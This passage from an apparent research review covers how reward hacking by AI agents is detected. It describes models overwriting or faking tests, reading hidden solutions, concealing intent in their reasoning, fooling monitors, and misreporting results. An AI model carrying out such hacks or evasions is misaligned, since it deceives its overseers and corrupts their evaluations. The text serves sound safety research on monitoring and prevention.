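An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, and means the detector usually gave honest runs higher scores than attempted shortcuts. It had probably learned to associate hacking with passing the visible tests, which many honest runs do and most failed shortcut attempts don't. The same reversal was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. When Qwen3-8B could only read the tests, the gap was small.

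Either label can be appropriate, depending on its use. Finding successful exploits is enough to judge which scores are inflated, but a developer who wants to discourage hacking during training also needs to find failed attempts.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained its monitor on answers from two versions of a model, one that hacked and one that didn't, and labelled each answer by the version that produced it. This takes much less work than judging every answer, but it mislabels honest answers from the hacking version, and the monitor may learn to recognise the version instead of the hack.

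Detectors that read activations also transfer unevenly. When *hacktrace* left one family of shortcuts out of training, its detectors still scored 0.99 on hardcoding and similar tricks, but only 0.76–0.82 on test tampering. On a different coding benchmark, a detector that had scored 0.987 fell to 0.634, while another version still scored 0.917.

A developer can nevertheless build such a detector before a model starts to hack. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had a separate language model write examples of hacking, of considering a hack and rejecting it, and of honest work. They ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever hacked, and trained a monitor on the resulting activations. Reinforcement learning then produced a version of the model that hacked often, and the unchanged monitor picked out the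 words involved in hacking with an AUROC of 0.995.

It also flagged every response from the new version that contained a known hack, with 14 false alarms among 553 responses. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit that did not appear in the final answer. The researchers knew in advance which three flaws the model could exploit and wrote their examples accordingly, so the result doesn't show that the monitor would recognise a hack nobody had foreseen.

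### Using the monitor in training

These results can all change once training rewards a model for satisfying the monitor. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), a language model that read an agent's chain of thought caught more hacking than monitors that saw only the outcome. When Baker and colleagues made such a monitor part of the reward, strong pressure to satisfy it led the agent to stop revealing its intent in its reasoning while it kept hacking.

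*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) shows that leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep it monitorable. Yan and Hewitt rewarded three open models only for their outputs, using a flawed reward for each of three tasks. One reward favoured answers that broke a word limit, another favoured judgements that preferred one company's chatbot, and the third favoured programs that passed some tests but not all. On average, the models hacked in 87% of responses, while identical models trained on the true reward did so in 5%.

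A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the word-limit task, the models discussed how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained a clue, such as a draft of the faulty program. Nobody had penalised the models for revealing anything. Training changed what they produced, but they continued to reason about the task in their prompt.

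Counting the words in the output would have caught all the word-limit hacks. For these hacks, seeing only the output, the lowest level of access, works better than seeing the chain of thought, which is a good argument against monitoring reasoning alone.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another language model compare high-reward responses with low-reward ones and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the models afresh, with this description in half of the prompts, so that the models learned to mention it in their reasoning. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. Most models still hacked about as often, and false alarms increased on some models trained on the correct reward.

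#### When a penalty favours concealment

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain when penalising detected cheating leads to concealed cheating. Suppose, for example, that passing a task earns 1 point and the penalty for detected cheating is 1 point. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 20% of concealed cheating, and the AI loses 0.1 points for the extra effort of concealment.

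| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Cheat openly | $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ |
| Cheat and conceal it | $1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$ |
| Work honestly, with an 80% chance of success | 0.8 |
| Work honestly, with a 30% chance of success | 0.3 |

The penalty makes honest work the best choice on the easier task, but on the harder one it replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. If the task is impossible, concealed cheating remains worthwhile until the monitor catches 90% of it. Hochberg finds that rewarding honest reports that a task can't be solved is one way to keep the incentives from always favouring concealment.

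#### Which monitors survived

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda tested penalties on Qwen3-4B in November 2026. The model could hack by overwriting tests in a coding task, agreeing with patients' wrong diagnoses, or filling biographies with invented facts. It answered without written reasoning, so the monitors were language models that judged its answers and probes that read its activations.

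In the coding task, most runs still ended in hacking when the researchers penalised flagged answers. When a probe flagged the answers, the model first used hacks that the probe had never recognised well, and then the model's activations shifted so that the probe's scores fell further. When a language-model judge flagged them, the model learned to write answers that the judge tended to accept. That judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs examined, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%.

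A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors whose verdicts were wrong at random in 10% or 30% of cases, and these worked as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because they follow a pattern, which random errors lack. Stronger judges also withstood training better than weaker ones, although the two had scored about the same beforehand.

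Weak penalties didn't stop the hacking, while very strong ones could teach the model mainly to satisfy the monitor. Under the strongest graded penalty, 40% of runs degenerated into answers that were nearly all wrong. Discarding flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations, but the model could still use hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

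Easier training problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, from 100% of runs to 60%. This fits Hochberg's model, since honest work earns more reward when the model being trained can often succeed. Using lessons from the coding task, Wong and colleagues reduced flattery in the medical task to the level of a model trained without the flaw. A stronger judge with a lower threshold stopped the growth of invented facts in the biographies, but a probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points.

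The other two studies had more success. In *hacktrace*, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. A strong penalty based on the model's activations cut this to 1–5% and raised honest passes from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. When the penalty was no larger than the reward for passing, a solution caught cheating could still earn at least as much as an honest failure, and much of the cheating remained.

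Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their monitor to reduce the reward for flagged responses. Hacking stayed near zero in three runs, each twice as long as the training that had originally produced the hacking, and the monitor still flagged nearly all known hacks afterwards. They also added the monitor's score directly to the training loss, so that training could adjust the activations to lower the score. By the end of that training, the original monitor no longer flagged known hacking responses.

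The main difference seems to be how closely the detector's training data matched the hack. The successful detectors were trained on examples of the same shortcuts that the model later used, whereas Wong and colleagues' first probe was trained on other kinds of data. When they trained a probe on hacks from the same coding task, it also suppressed hacking in new runs, although the activations still shifted. These experiments therefore support penalising hacks that developers already understand, but offer much less support for using a general monitor to prevent unknown ones.

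To find out whether a penalty has worked, a developer needs a second monitor that took no part in training, preferably one that reads different evidence. When *hacktrace* used a word-frequency detector as the penalty, the detector's AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating returned to 46% of them. The activation detector, which was kept out of that training, flagged 96% of the cheating solutions. Wong and colleagues' extra judges were less useful as a check, because they read the same answers as the first judge and many of the same things fooled them.

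## How the complexity of the environment changes detection

Most of the monitors described so far read fairly short records. RH-Detect left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, and its stronger detectors were still less accurate on the sources where agents used tools over many turns. Agents now take on jobs that last for hours and involve thousands of steps. These jobs differ from short exercises in several ways, not all of which make detection harder.

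| Part of complexity | How it could help a monitor | How it could hinder a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | A hack that takes many steps leaves many traces | There are more honest steps to search, and more chances of a false alarm |
| Range of actions | An action with no honest purpose stands out | Nobody can list every possible hack in advance |
| Hidden information | Tests that the agent can't see expose shortcuts | The monitor may lack information it needs too |
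| Number of agents | Agents can report one another | Several agents can each carry out a harmless-looking part of a hack |
| Difficulty of recomputing the result | A sudden perfect score on a very hard task is suspicious | There may be no correct result to compare with |

### Small worlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced some of the simplest environments for studying reward hacking. They were grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, where the agent had four possible moves and an episode lasted at most 100 steps. Each environment had a reward function that the agent learned from and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designers wanted.

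The boat race is a simple version of CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise, so it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by sailing round the track. The performance function counts progress round the track, so this scores nothing. In another environment, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. It can put a bucket over its head to make all the plants look watered, but the performance function counts only the plants that are actually watered.

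Comparing the two scores is enough to detect these hacks without a monitor. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, which earned high visible rewards but did badly on the hidden scores. The method works only because they wrote a performance function for each board, and they point out that designers have no access to one in real applications. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of the same boards and again reported both scores. Length was a constraint even here, and the study cut episodes to 50 steps to save computation.

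### Abrupt shifts in richer simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used a video game and more realistic simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose control. They trained agents of increasing capability on nine flawed proxy rewards and measured their performance with the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger neural networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

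In one traffic simulation, the intended goal was a short average commute and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller neural networks merged the car they controlled onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped car's passengers never reached their destinations.

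Finer control had a similar effect to a larger network. When the traffic agent could choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly with little change in the proxy. Someone watching only the proxy would have missed the fall in true reward in both cases.

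Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They chose a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results, and measured how differently a new policy would act in the same situations. Three versions of this detector had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.89 on five tasks, and each scored below 0.6 on at least one task. This approach is difficult partly because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

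The results don't show that detection gets harder as the range of actions grows. In the epidemic task, the agent could only tighten, relax or maintain restrictions, yet one detector had an AUROC of 0.45 and another 0.88. Each task also had only 10 to 23 policies. One traffic task had seven bad policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs of a bad policy and an acceptable one. An AUROC of 0.81 on that task means the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly, and one more correct pair would have raised the AUROC by almost 0.05.

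### Longer and harder tasks for language-model agents

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) varied the length of tasks directly. It covers four kinds of work: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs, and rebuilding datasets from scattered files. Agents do either single tasks or chains of up to seven, where later tasks need the results of earlier ones. It tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025.

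The models rarely hacked in chains of one or two tasks. The hacking rate rose moderately up to four tasks, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. At five tasks it averaged 8.1%, compared with 2.3% for chains of much simpler tasks.

Some increase is expected because a longer chain gives a model more chances to hack. A model that hacked on 1% of tasks, whatever the length of the chain, would hack in about 7% of seven-task chains. But that would produce a steady rise, not a jump at five tasks. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first one graded on data the agents can't see, so they can't check their own work as they can on the first four. An agent that can't tell whether its honest work will pass has more reason to take a shortcut. The jump appeared in all four kinds of work, which supports this explanation. However, Thaman ran only five chains of each length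 per model, or 65 per length across all models, so a single hack changes the rate for a given length by 1.5 percentage points.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with two to ten times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory. The available exploits stayed the same. A typical successful honest run needed 23 tool calls instead of 12, and none of the 13 models hacked less often.

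| Model | Hacking rate, standard tasks | Hacking rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are not statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear. A model that never hacks on easy tasks may still hack on hard ones.

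Thaman made the environment more secure by removing grading data from the agent's reach, protecting the grading program, varying intermediate outputs between runs and verifying each step. Together these measures reduced hacking from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The most effective single measure, protecting the grading program, reduced hacking to 3.8% on its own.

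All these figures are frequencies of hacking. Detectability depends on how many hacks Thaman's rules missed. The evidence on that comes from an audit of 100 runs, in which Thaman confirmed 47 of 50 flagged runs as hacks (94%) and found no hacks in the 50 unflagged runs.

The second result is encouraging, but finding no hacks in 50 unflagged runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with hacks in up to about 6% of all unflagged runs. If the rules flag 65 of 1,000 runs and 61 of those are real hacks, the other 935 runs could contain up to 54 more, and the rules could have caught as few as 53% of the hacks. The true share is probably much higher, but a sample of 50 is too small to establish that.

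Thaman didn't break down the audit results by chain length or difficulty. If the rules miss more hacks in longer chains, that could explain why the measured rate stops rising after length five.

### How false alarms build up over a long run

A monitor can judge each step of a run separately and flag the whole run if any step looks suspicious. If it wrongly flags an honest step with probability $\alpha$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an honest run of $n$ steps is

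$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the results are:

| Steps in the run | Honest runs flagged | Per-step rate needed to flag only 1% of honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2.6% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 200 | 18% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 1 in 200,000 |

A monitor that works well on short runs would therefore flag most honest runs of 2,000 steps. Raising its threshold would reduce the false alarms but make it miss more hacks.

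In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. An agent with an odd but harmless habit may trigger the same false alarm many times in one run and never in another. If false alarms came in bursts of 20, the monitor would flag about 10% of honest 2,000-step runs instead of 86%. That share would still grow with run length, but more slowly.

A longer run also gives the monitor more chances to catch a hack that takes several steps. If the monitor has an independent 30% chance of detecting each hacking step, it catches a one-step hack 30% of the time and a ten-step hack 97% of the time. Long runs therefore make detection hardest when the hack is short.

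Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a mathematical limit that applies to any monitor reading a single run. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of records from honest runs and $P_1$ the distribution from runs with a violation. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations it flags and the share of honest runs it passes, is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

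where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a hacking step never resembles an honest one, the distance stays at 1 however many honest steps surround it. If honest steps sometimes look like the hack, adding more of them brings the distributions closer together, and even a perfect monitor does worse.

Language models fall well short of this limit. Xu tested them on leaks of one customer's data to another, including cases where the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of those cases without false alarms. Nine language models averaged about 60% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them what to check raised the average to 84%.

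Xu also varied session length from 2 to 64 turns. Two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than guessing on long ones. This is the most direct evidence that length alone can make a monitor fail. However, the sessions tested for data leaks, not reward hacking, and most of the monitors did not decline this sharply.

### Audits of runs with thousands of steps

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audited some of the longest runs in any study of reward hacking. Its 20 software projects, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of the chat program Slack, would each take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each project five times, making 1,300 runs with a median length of 2,347 steps.

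A language-model judge examined each run's log, submitted files and verifier output, and gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In 13.8% of runs the score was at least 0.3, which meant that the agent had done something that looked like an exploit. In 132 runs (10.2%) it was at least 0.85, which meant that the agent had submitted work containing a deliberate way around the verifier. None of these submissions earned any reward.

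The rates varied enormously between models. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

Some of the hacks left a lot of evidence because they took 30 or 40 steps to carry out. One agent, asked to rewrite Kubernetes in Rust, decided after about 25 steps that this wasn't feasible. It then arranged for 3,005 dummy tests to replace the real ones, because the verifier required at least 3,000 to pass. The agent described the plan openly in its reasoning, and the verifier's integrity checks caught the hack.

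Another agent did a lot of honest work before it hacked. Its task included writing a program to reject invalid files, but around step 1,505 it decided to recognise the particular files used in the tests instead. A monitor that read only the first 1,000 steps would have found no hacking. The code the agent wrote looked like a real validator, but the hack failed because the verifier rebuilt its testing program from the specification before scoring.

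The defences may miss some hacks. The judge could identify only hacks that left a trace in the log or set off one of the verifier's alarms. If a hack fooled both the verifier and the judge, the run would count as an honest success. Desai and colleagues say they haven't measured how many hacks the audit missed, and they treat their rates as lower bounds.

Expert reviewers could feasibly narrow that gap, because they would have fewer than 400 runs to examine closely. Only a successful run can contain a hack that earned reward, and no combination of model and software succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

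The audit was still worthwhile, because 47 runs contained suspicious actions but no submitted exploit. Checking only the final submission would have made an abandoned hack look like an ordinary failure.

### Finding one command among hundreds

To measure how many hacks a monitor misses, researchers need long runs in which they know where the hacks are. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench, a benchmark of such runs, in October. It contains 169 runs in which agents hacked while doing machine-learning research. In 41 runs the hacks arose naturally. For the other 128, a language model inserted hacking commands into an existing run and changed later outputs to match. Two other models audited the results, and people settled the models' disagreements.

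The median run has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. The monitor reads the whole run and has to identify the hacking commands by number.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 73% | 65% |
| Muse Wonder | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 69% | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37% | 33% | 32% |

Precision and recall here refer to individual commands, not whole runs. F1 can be lower than both because Li and colleagues calculate all three for each run and then average them. On average, the best monitor missed over a quarter of the hacking commands in a run. GLM-5.2 did worst of the eight monitors tested, although it had inserted the hacks.

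These figures probably understate how often a monitor would detect that something was wrong with a run, because a monitor that flagged the right part of the run but named the wrong command would score zero. But the benchmark has no honest runs, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag one. A monitor that treats every run as hacked would therefore do better on the benchmark than in real use.

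Long runs are harder to monitor, but a monitor also needs to understand the research to see why an action is a hack. In one category of hack, agents leave unfavourable results out of their reports, for instance by reporting the best version of a model when the task required the final one. Selecting the best version would be legitimate in many other projects. Li and colleagues don't report the results by run length, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is due to long runs.

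The selection of natural hacks may also make the benchmark easier. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen the runs for candidates, so the benchmark excludes any natural hack that the model missed.

### When the right result is hard to recompute

Evaluators can avoid much of this reading by checking the result directly, but this becomes harder as projects grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and hidden tests on 30 programming tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests checked features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables one at a time, and a hidden test would use both in one query.

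All the agents could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the project. The 90th percentile of the gap across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

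Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, which seems too broad. Some of it clearly came from hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the tests. But an honest agent might also produce a gap if it built each feature properly and failed to make them work together, especially in a large system. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused much of the gap.

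Hidden tests therefore still find bad results on large projects, but a failed test is even weaker evidence of hacking there than for a short program. Someone also has to be able to write the hidden tests. Each SpecBench task comes with a reference solution that passes all the tests, but the designers of a new system seldom have such a solution.

### Several agents at once

More agents mean more records to search, and a hack by one agent can lead others to hack too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether hacking spreads this way in November with 20,111 agents. They solved programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% when the record contained only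 honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results measure how hacking spreads, not how easy it is to detect. Vaid could count the cheats easily because no honest program passed the faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". Detection did not prevent the spread, because the rejected work stayed where other agents could read it.

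The pattern could make a monitor's search more efficient. At the rates Vaid found, checking a known cheater's six neighbours would turn up two or three more cheats on average, while checking six agents with no cheating neighbour would usually turn up none.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for the build-up of false alarms is to review the flagged steps instead of rejecting the whole run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, an honest run of 2,000 steps contains two false alarms on average. At five minutes each, checking the false alarms in 1,000 such runs would take about 170 hours, which is a lot of time but far less than reading all two million steps would take.

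A monitor can also read a long run in parts. When Li and colleagues looked for natural hacks, they split each run into eight parts because that had found the most hacks in a pilot study. But a hack spread over two parts may look harmless in both. A monitor can compensate by keeping track of suspicious connections as it reads. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread gradually over several code changes. Adding a monitor that tracked links between the changes reduced the share of attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. Monitors that only saw more of the history did substantially worse.

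Telling monitors what to look for helped in Xu's tests, but it requires someone to anticipate the hack. Kezendirane's monitor, for example, caught the two cheats that its prompt described but missed a third that the prompt didn't mention.

Securing the environment prevents hacks instead of detecting them, and the hacks that remain can be harder to find. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs with 65 hacks, 57 interfere with the grading files and 8 are subtler. A monitor that catches all of the first kind and half of the second has a true-positive rate of 94%. If better security stops the 57, hacking falls by 88%, about as much as in Thaman's experiment, but the monitor's true-positive rate falls to 50%. The developer is still much better off, because the monitor misses the same four hacks and there are far fewer hacks overall, but someone who looked only at the true-positive rate would conclude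 the opposite.

Each new task also needs its own security work. SWE-Marathon required a reference solution for each project, integrity checks chosen to suit it, and a search for exploits by other agents before release. That search led to fixes for 12 exploits. Running the full benchmark five times for each combination of model and software costs tens of thousands of dollars, so developers can't repeat it after every small change.

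### Whether instruments can make length irrelevant

Tools such as access logs and integrity checks can detect many hacks without anyone reading the run. Comparing the hash of a grading file takes no longer after 2,000 steps than after 20. On this view, hacks in long runs are hard to detect mostly because language models are being used for a job that ordinary software does better.

There is good evidence that detection depends on which records are checked. Among models with visible reasoning, 28% of the hacks that Thaman's rules found came with no stated rationale, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed them. In *SWE-Marathon*, integrity checks stopped elaborate hacks in very long runs. In *BenchShield*, the language model that did worse than guessing had a transcript of what the agent had tried to do. It lacked the grader's code, which it needed to tell which attempts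 could affect the score, and the record of the outcome, which it needed to tell whether one had.

Instruments detect only what their designers thought to record, and more places need watching as the range of possible actions grows. Desai and colleagues describe their own checks as "tripwires, not airtight defences" and expect some new exploits to get past them.

Instruments can also raise more false alarms on longer tasks. An agent may open a forbidden file by accident during a broad search through a folder, as the agents in Ghosh's experiment did, and each additional search makes it more likely that this happens at least once.

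Instruments seem likely to keep detection reliable in long runs when a hack changes a protected file or produces a result that someone can recompute. Researchers could test this by placing the same hacks in runs of different lengths, adding matching honest runs, and comparing monitors with and without the instruments' records. Labelling would be easier in environments where a program can verify each hack.

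Detecting other hacks still requires someone to understand the work. Suppose an agent trains a model from 20 random starting points and reports only the best result, when the task called for the average. The agent has opened no forbidden file, and rerunning the best version will reproduce the reported score. The log contains the other 19 results, but a monitor has to find them and know that the report should have included them.

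## False alarms, missed cases and how detectors are checked

To measure how many hacks a monitor catches, researchers need runs they already know contain hacks. They usually know this because something gave the hack away, such as an absurd score or an admission in the agent's reasoning. Because of this ground-truth problem, the measured true-positive rate is the share of noticeable hacks that the monitor catches, and the share of all hacks it catches may be much lower.

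### Hacks that never reach the benchmark

METR's staff found the unprompted hacks in the MALT dataset through odd scores and keyword searches, so an agent that got a believable score by cheating and never wrote about cheating was unlikely to be included.

Suppose, for example, that a collection of runs contains 120 blatant hacks and 80 subtle ones. Researchers search the runs and find 90% of the blatant hacks and 10% of the subtle ones. They then test a monitor that catches 95% of blatant hacks and 20% of subtle ones.

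| | Blatant hacks | Subtle hacks | Share the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the benchmark | 108 | 8 | 90% |
| In all the runs | 120 | 80 | 65% |

The search missed 84 hacks. If the researchers treat those runs as honest, they will count a false alarm each time the monitor catches one. The benchmark can therefore overstate both the share of hacks a monitor catches and the share of honest runs it wrongly flags.

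The search method can also change the measured frequency of hacking. Cybench is a set of security exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that one earlier audit found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models and audited every run individually. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs, for instance by looking up published solutions. The audits covered different models, which accounts for some of the gap between 3.4% and 37.1%, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to the models alone.

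A hack can also go undetected because nobody gave the run to a monitor. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

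Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan.

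### When the label itself is in dispute

Some reward-hacking labels depend on how the task was worded. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model was told that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Astra had access to a chess engine and used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, but never disclosed this. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. In five further games, Astra did not use the engine and lost.

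NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the prompt prohibited it and whatever the model understood. By that definition, if the evaluator wanted to measure unaided chess, Astra cheated in all 20 games and the scores were worthless. This is the right definition for deciding whether a test measured what it was meant to. But the 20 games are still weak evidence that Astra would break an instruction it understood, and the five later games suggest that it wouldn't, at least in this setting.

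### Tasks with no honest way to pass

One way around the ground-truth problem is to set a task that an honest agent can't pass. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model change the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results from the same input. The agent is told to follow the specification, and to stop and report any faulty test. Any program that passes must therefore violate the specification, so evaluators can detect the violation without reading the transcript.

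The agents could read and edit the tests. Some rewrote them, and others recognised the particular test inputs. More inventive agents counted how often the tests had called a function and changed its output accordingly, or returned an object that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

| | LiveCodeBench (short contest problems) | SWE-bench (bugs in large projects) |
|---|---|---|
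| GPT-5's cheating rate, one-off version | 2.9% | 76% |
| Hacked runs used to test monitors | 193 | 2,371 |
| Share caught by Claude monitors | 86–89% | 42–65% |

The last row is unusually good evidence about missed cases because a hack only had to work to enter the sample, whether or not it looked suspicious. On the larger projects, Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker monitor, missed at least half of the hacks, and Claude Opus 4 missed more than a third.

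In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to make a database tool use new option names instead of outdated ones, but the altered test required the outdated names to take precedence. The agent wrote code that preferred the outdated names and called this backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task required. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

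They also ran the monitors on the ordinary versions of the benchmarks, which a model can pass honestly. When they checked some of the flagged runs by hand, most were real hacks. The share of ordinary runs that a monitor flags is therefore only an upper limit on its false-positive rate.

The cheating rates are less general than the detection results. On the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with one prompt and 1% with a stricter one. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, letting it stop and ask for a person reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. GPT-5's low LiveCodeBench rate of 2.9% is also uncertain, since it represents three tasks out of 103 and a few faulty alterations could account for it. The researchers tested each altered SWE-bench task against a known correct solution and discarded any that the solution passed, but they had no such solutions for LiveCodeBench.

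### Loopholes that record their own use

Another approach is to plant a loophole and automatically record when it is used. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) did this with 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. Each game came with a mock file system containing something the player could exploit. A program checked every action and recorded a hack when the agent used the loophole. The paper tested 12 models, each on series of three games, and counted a series as hacked if the model hacked any game in it.

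| Planted loophole | Games that include it | Average share of series hacked |
|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 13 | 12.7% |
| A bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% |
| A file revealing the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% |
| A file that feeds text to the opponent | 8 | 3.8% |

The average rate of use across the four loopholes was 17.2%, but models that avoided one loophole often used another. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of series and the solution file in 10%. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of series.

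Like Ghosh's file sensor, the alarm records an act but not the reason for it. For example, the planted bug in Minesweeper reveals the mines when a player uncovers the same square twice, which a confused player might do by mistake. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 triggered bugs in 40% and 36% of series without ever using a planted file. They may exploit bugs more readily than files, or some of the triggers may have been accidental. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models may trigger a bug inadvertently, and that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

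In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni extended the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put each task's reference solution and hidden tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every attempt to read or change them. They ran five models on every task with five versions of the prompt, for 2,225 runs in all. The next table shows, for three of the models, the share of runs in which the model opened the files.

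| Warning in the prompt | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any hacking vulnerability | 17.4% | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting an information leak | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access solution or test files | 1.1% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

The rate across all models and prompts was 16.4%, but this average depends on the mix of warnings the researchers chose. A developer who doesn't know which loopholes an environment contains can give only a general warning, as in the second row. With that warning, every model still opened the files in more than a tenth of its runs.

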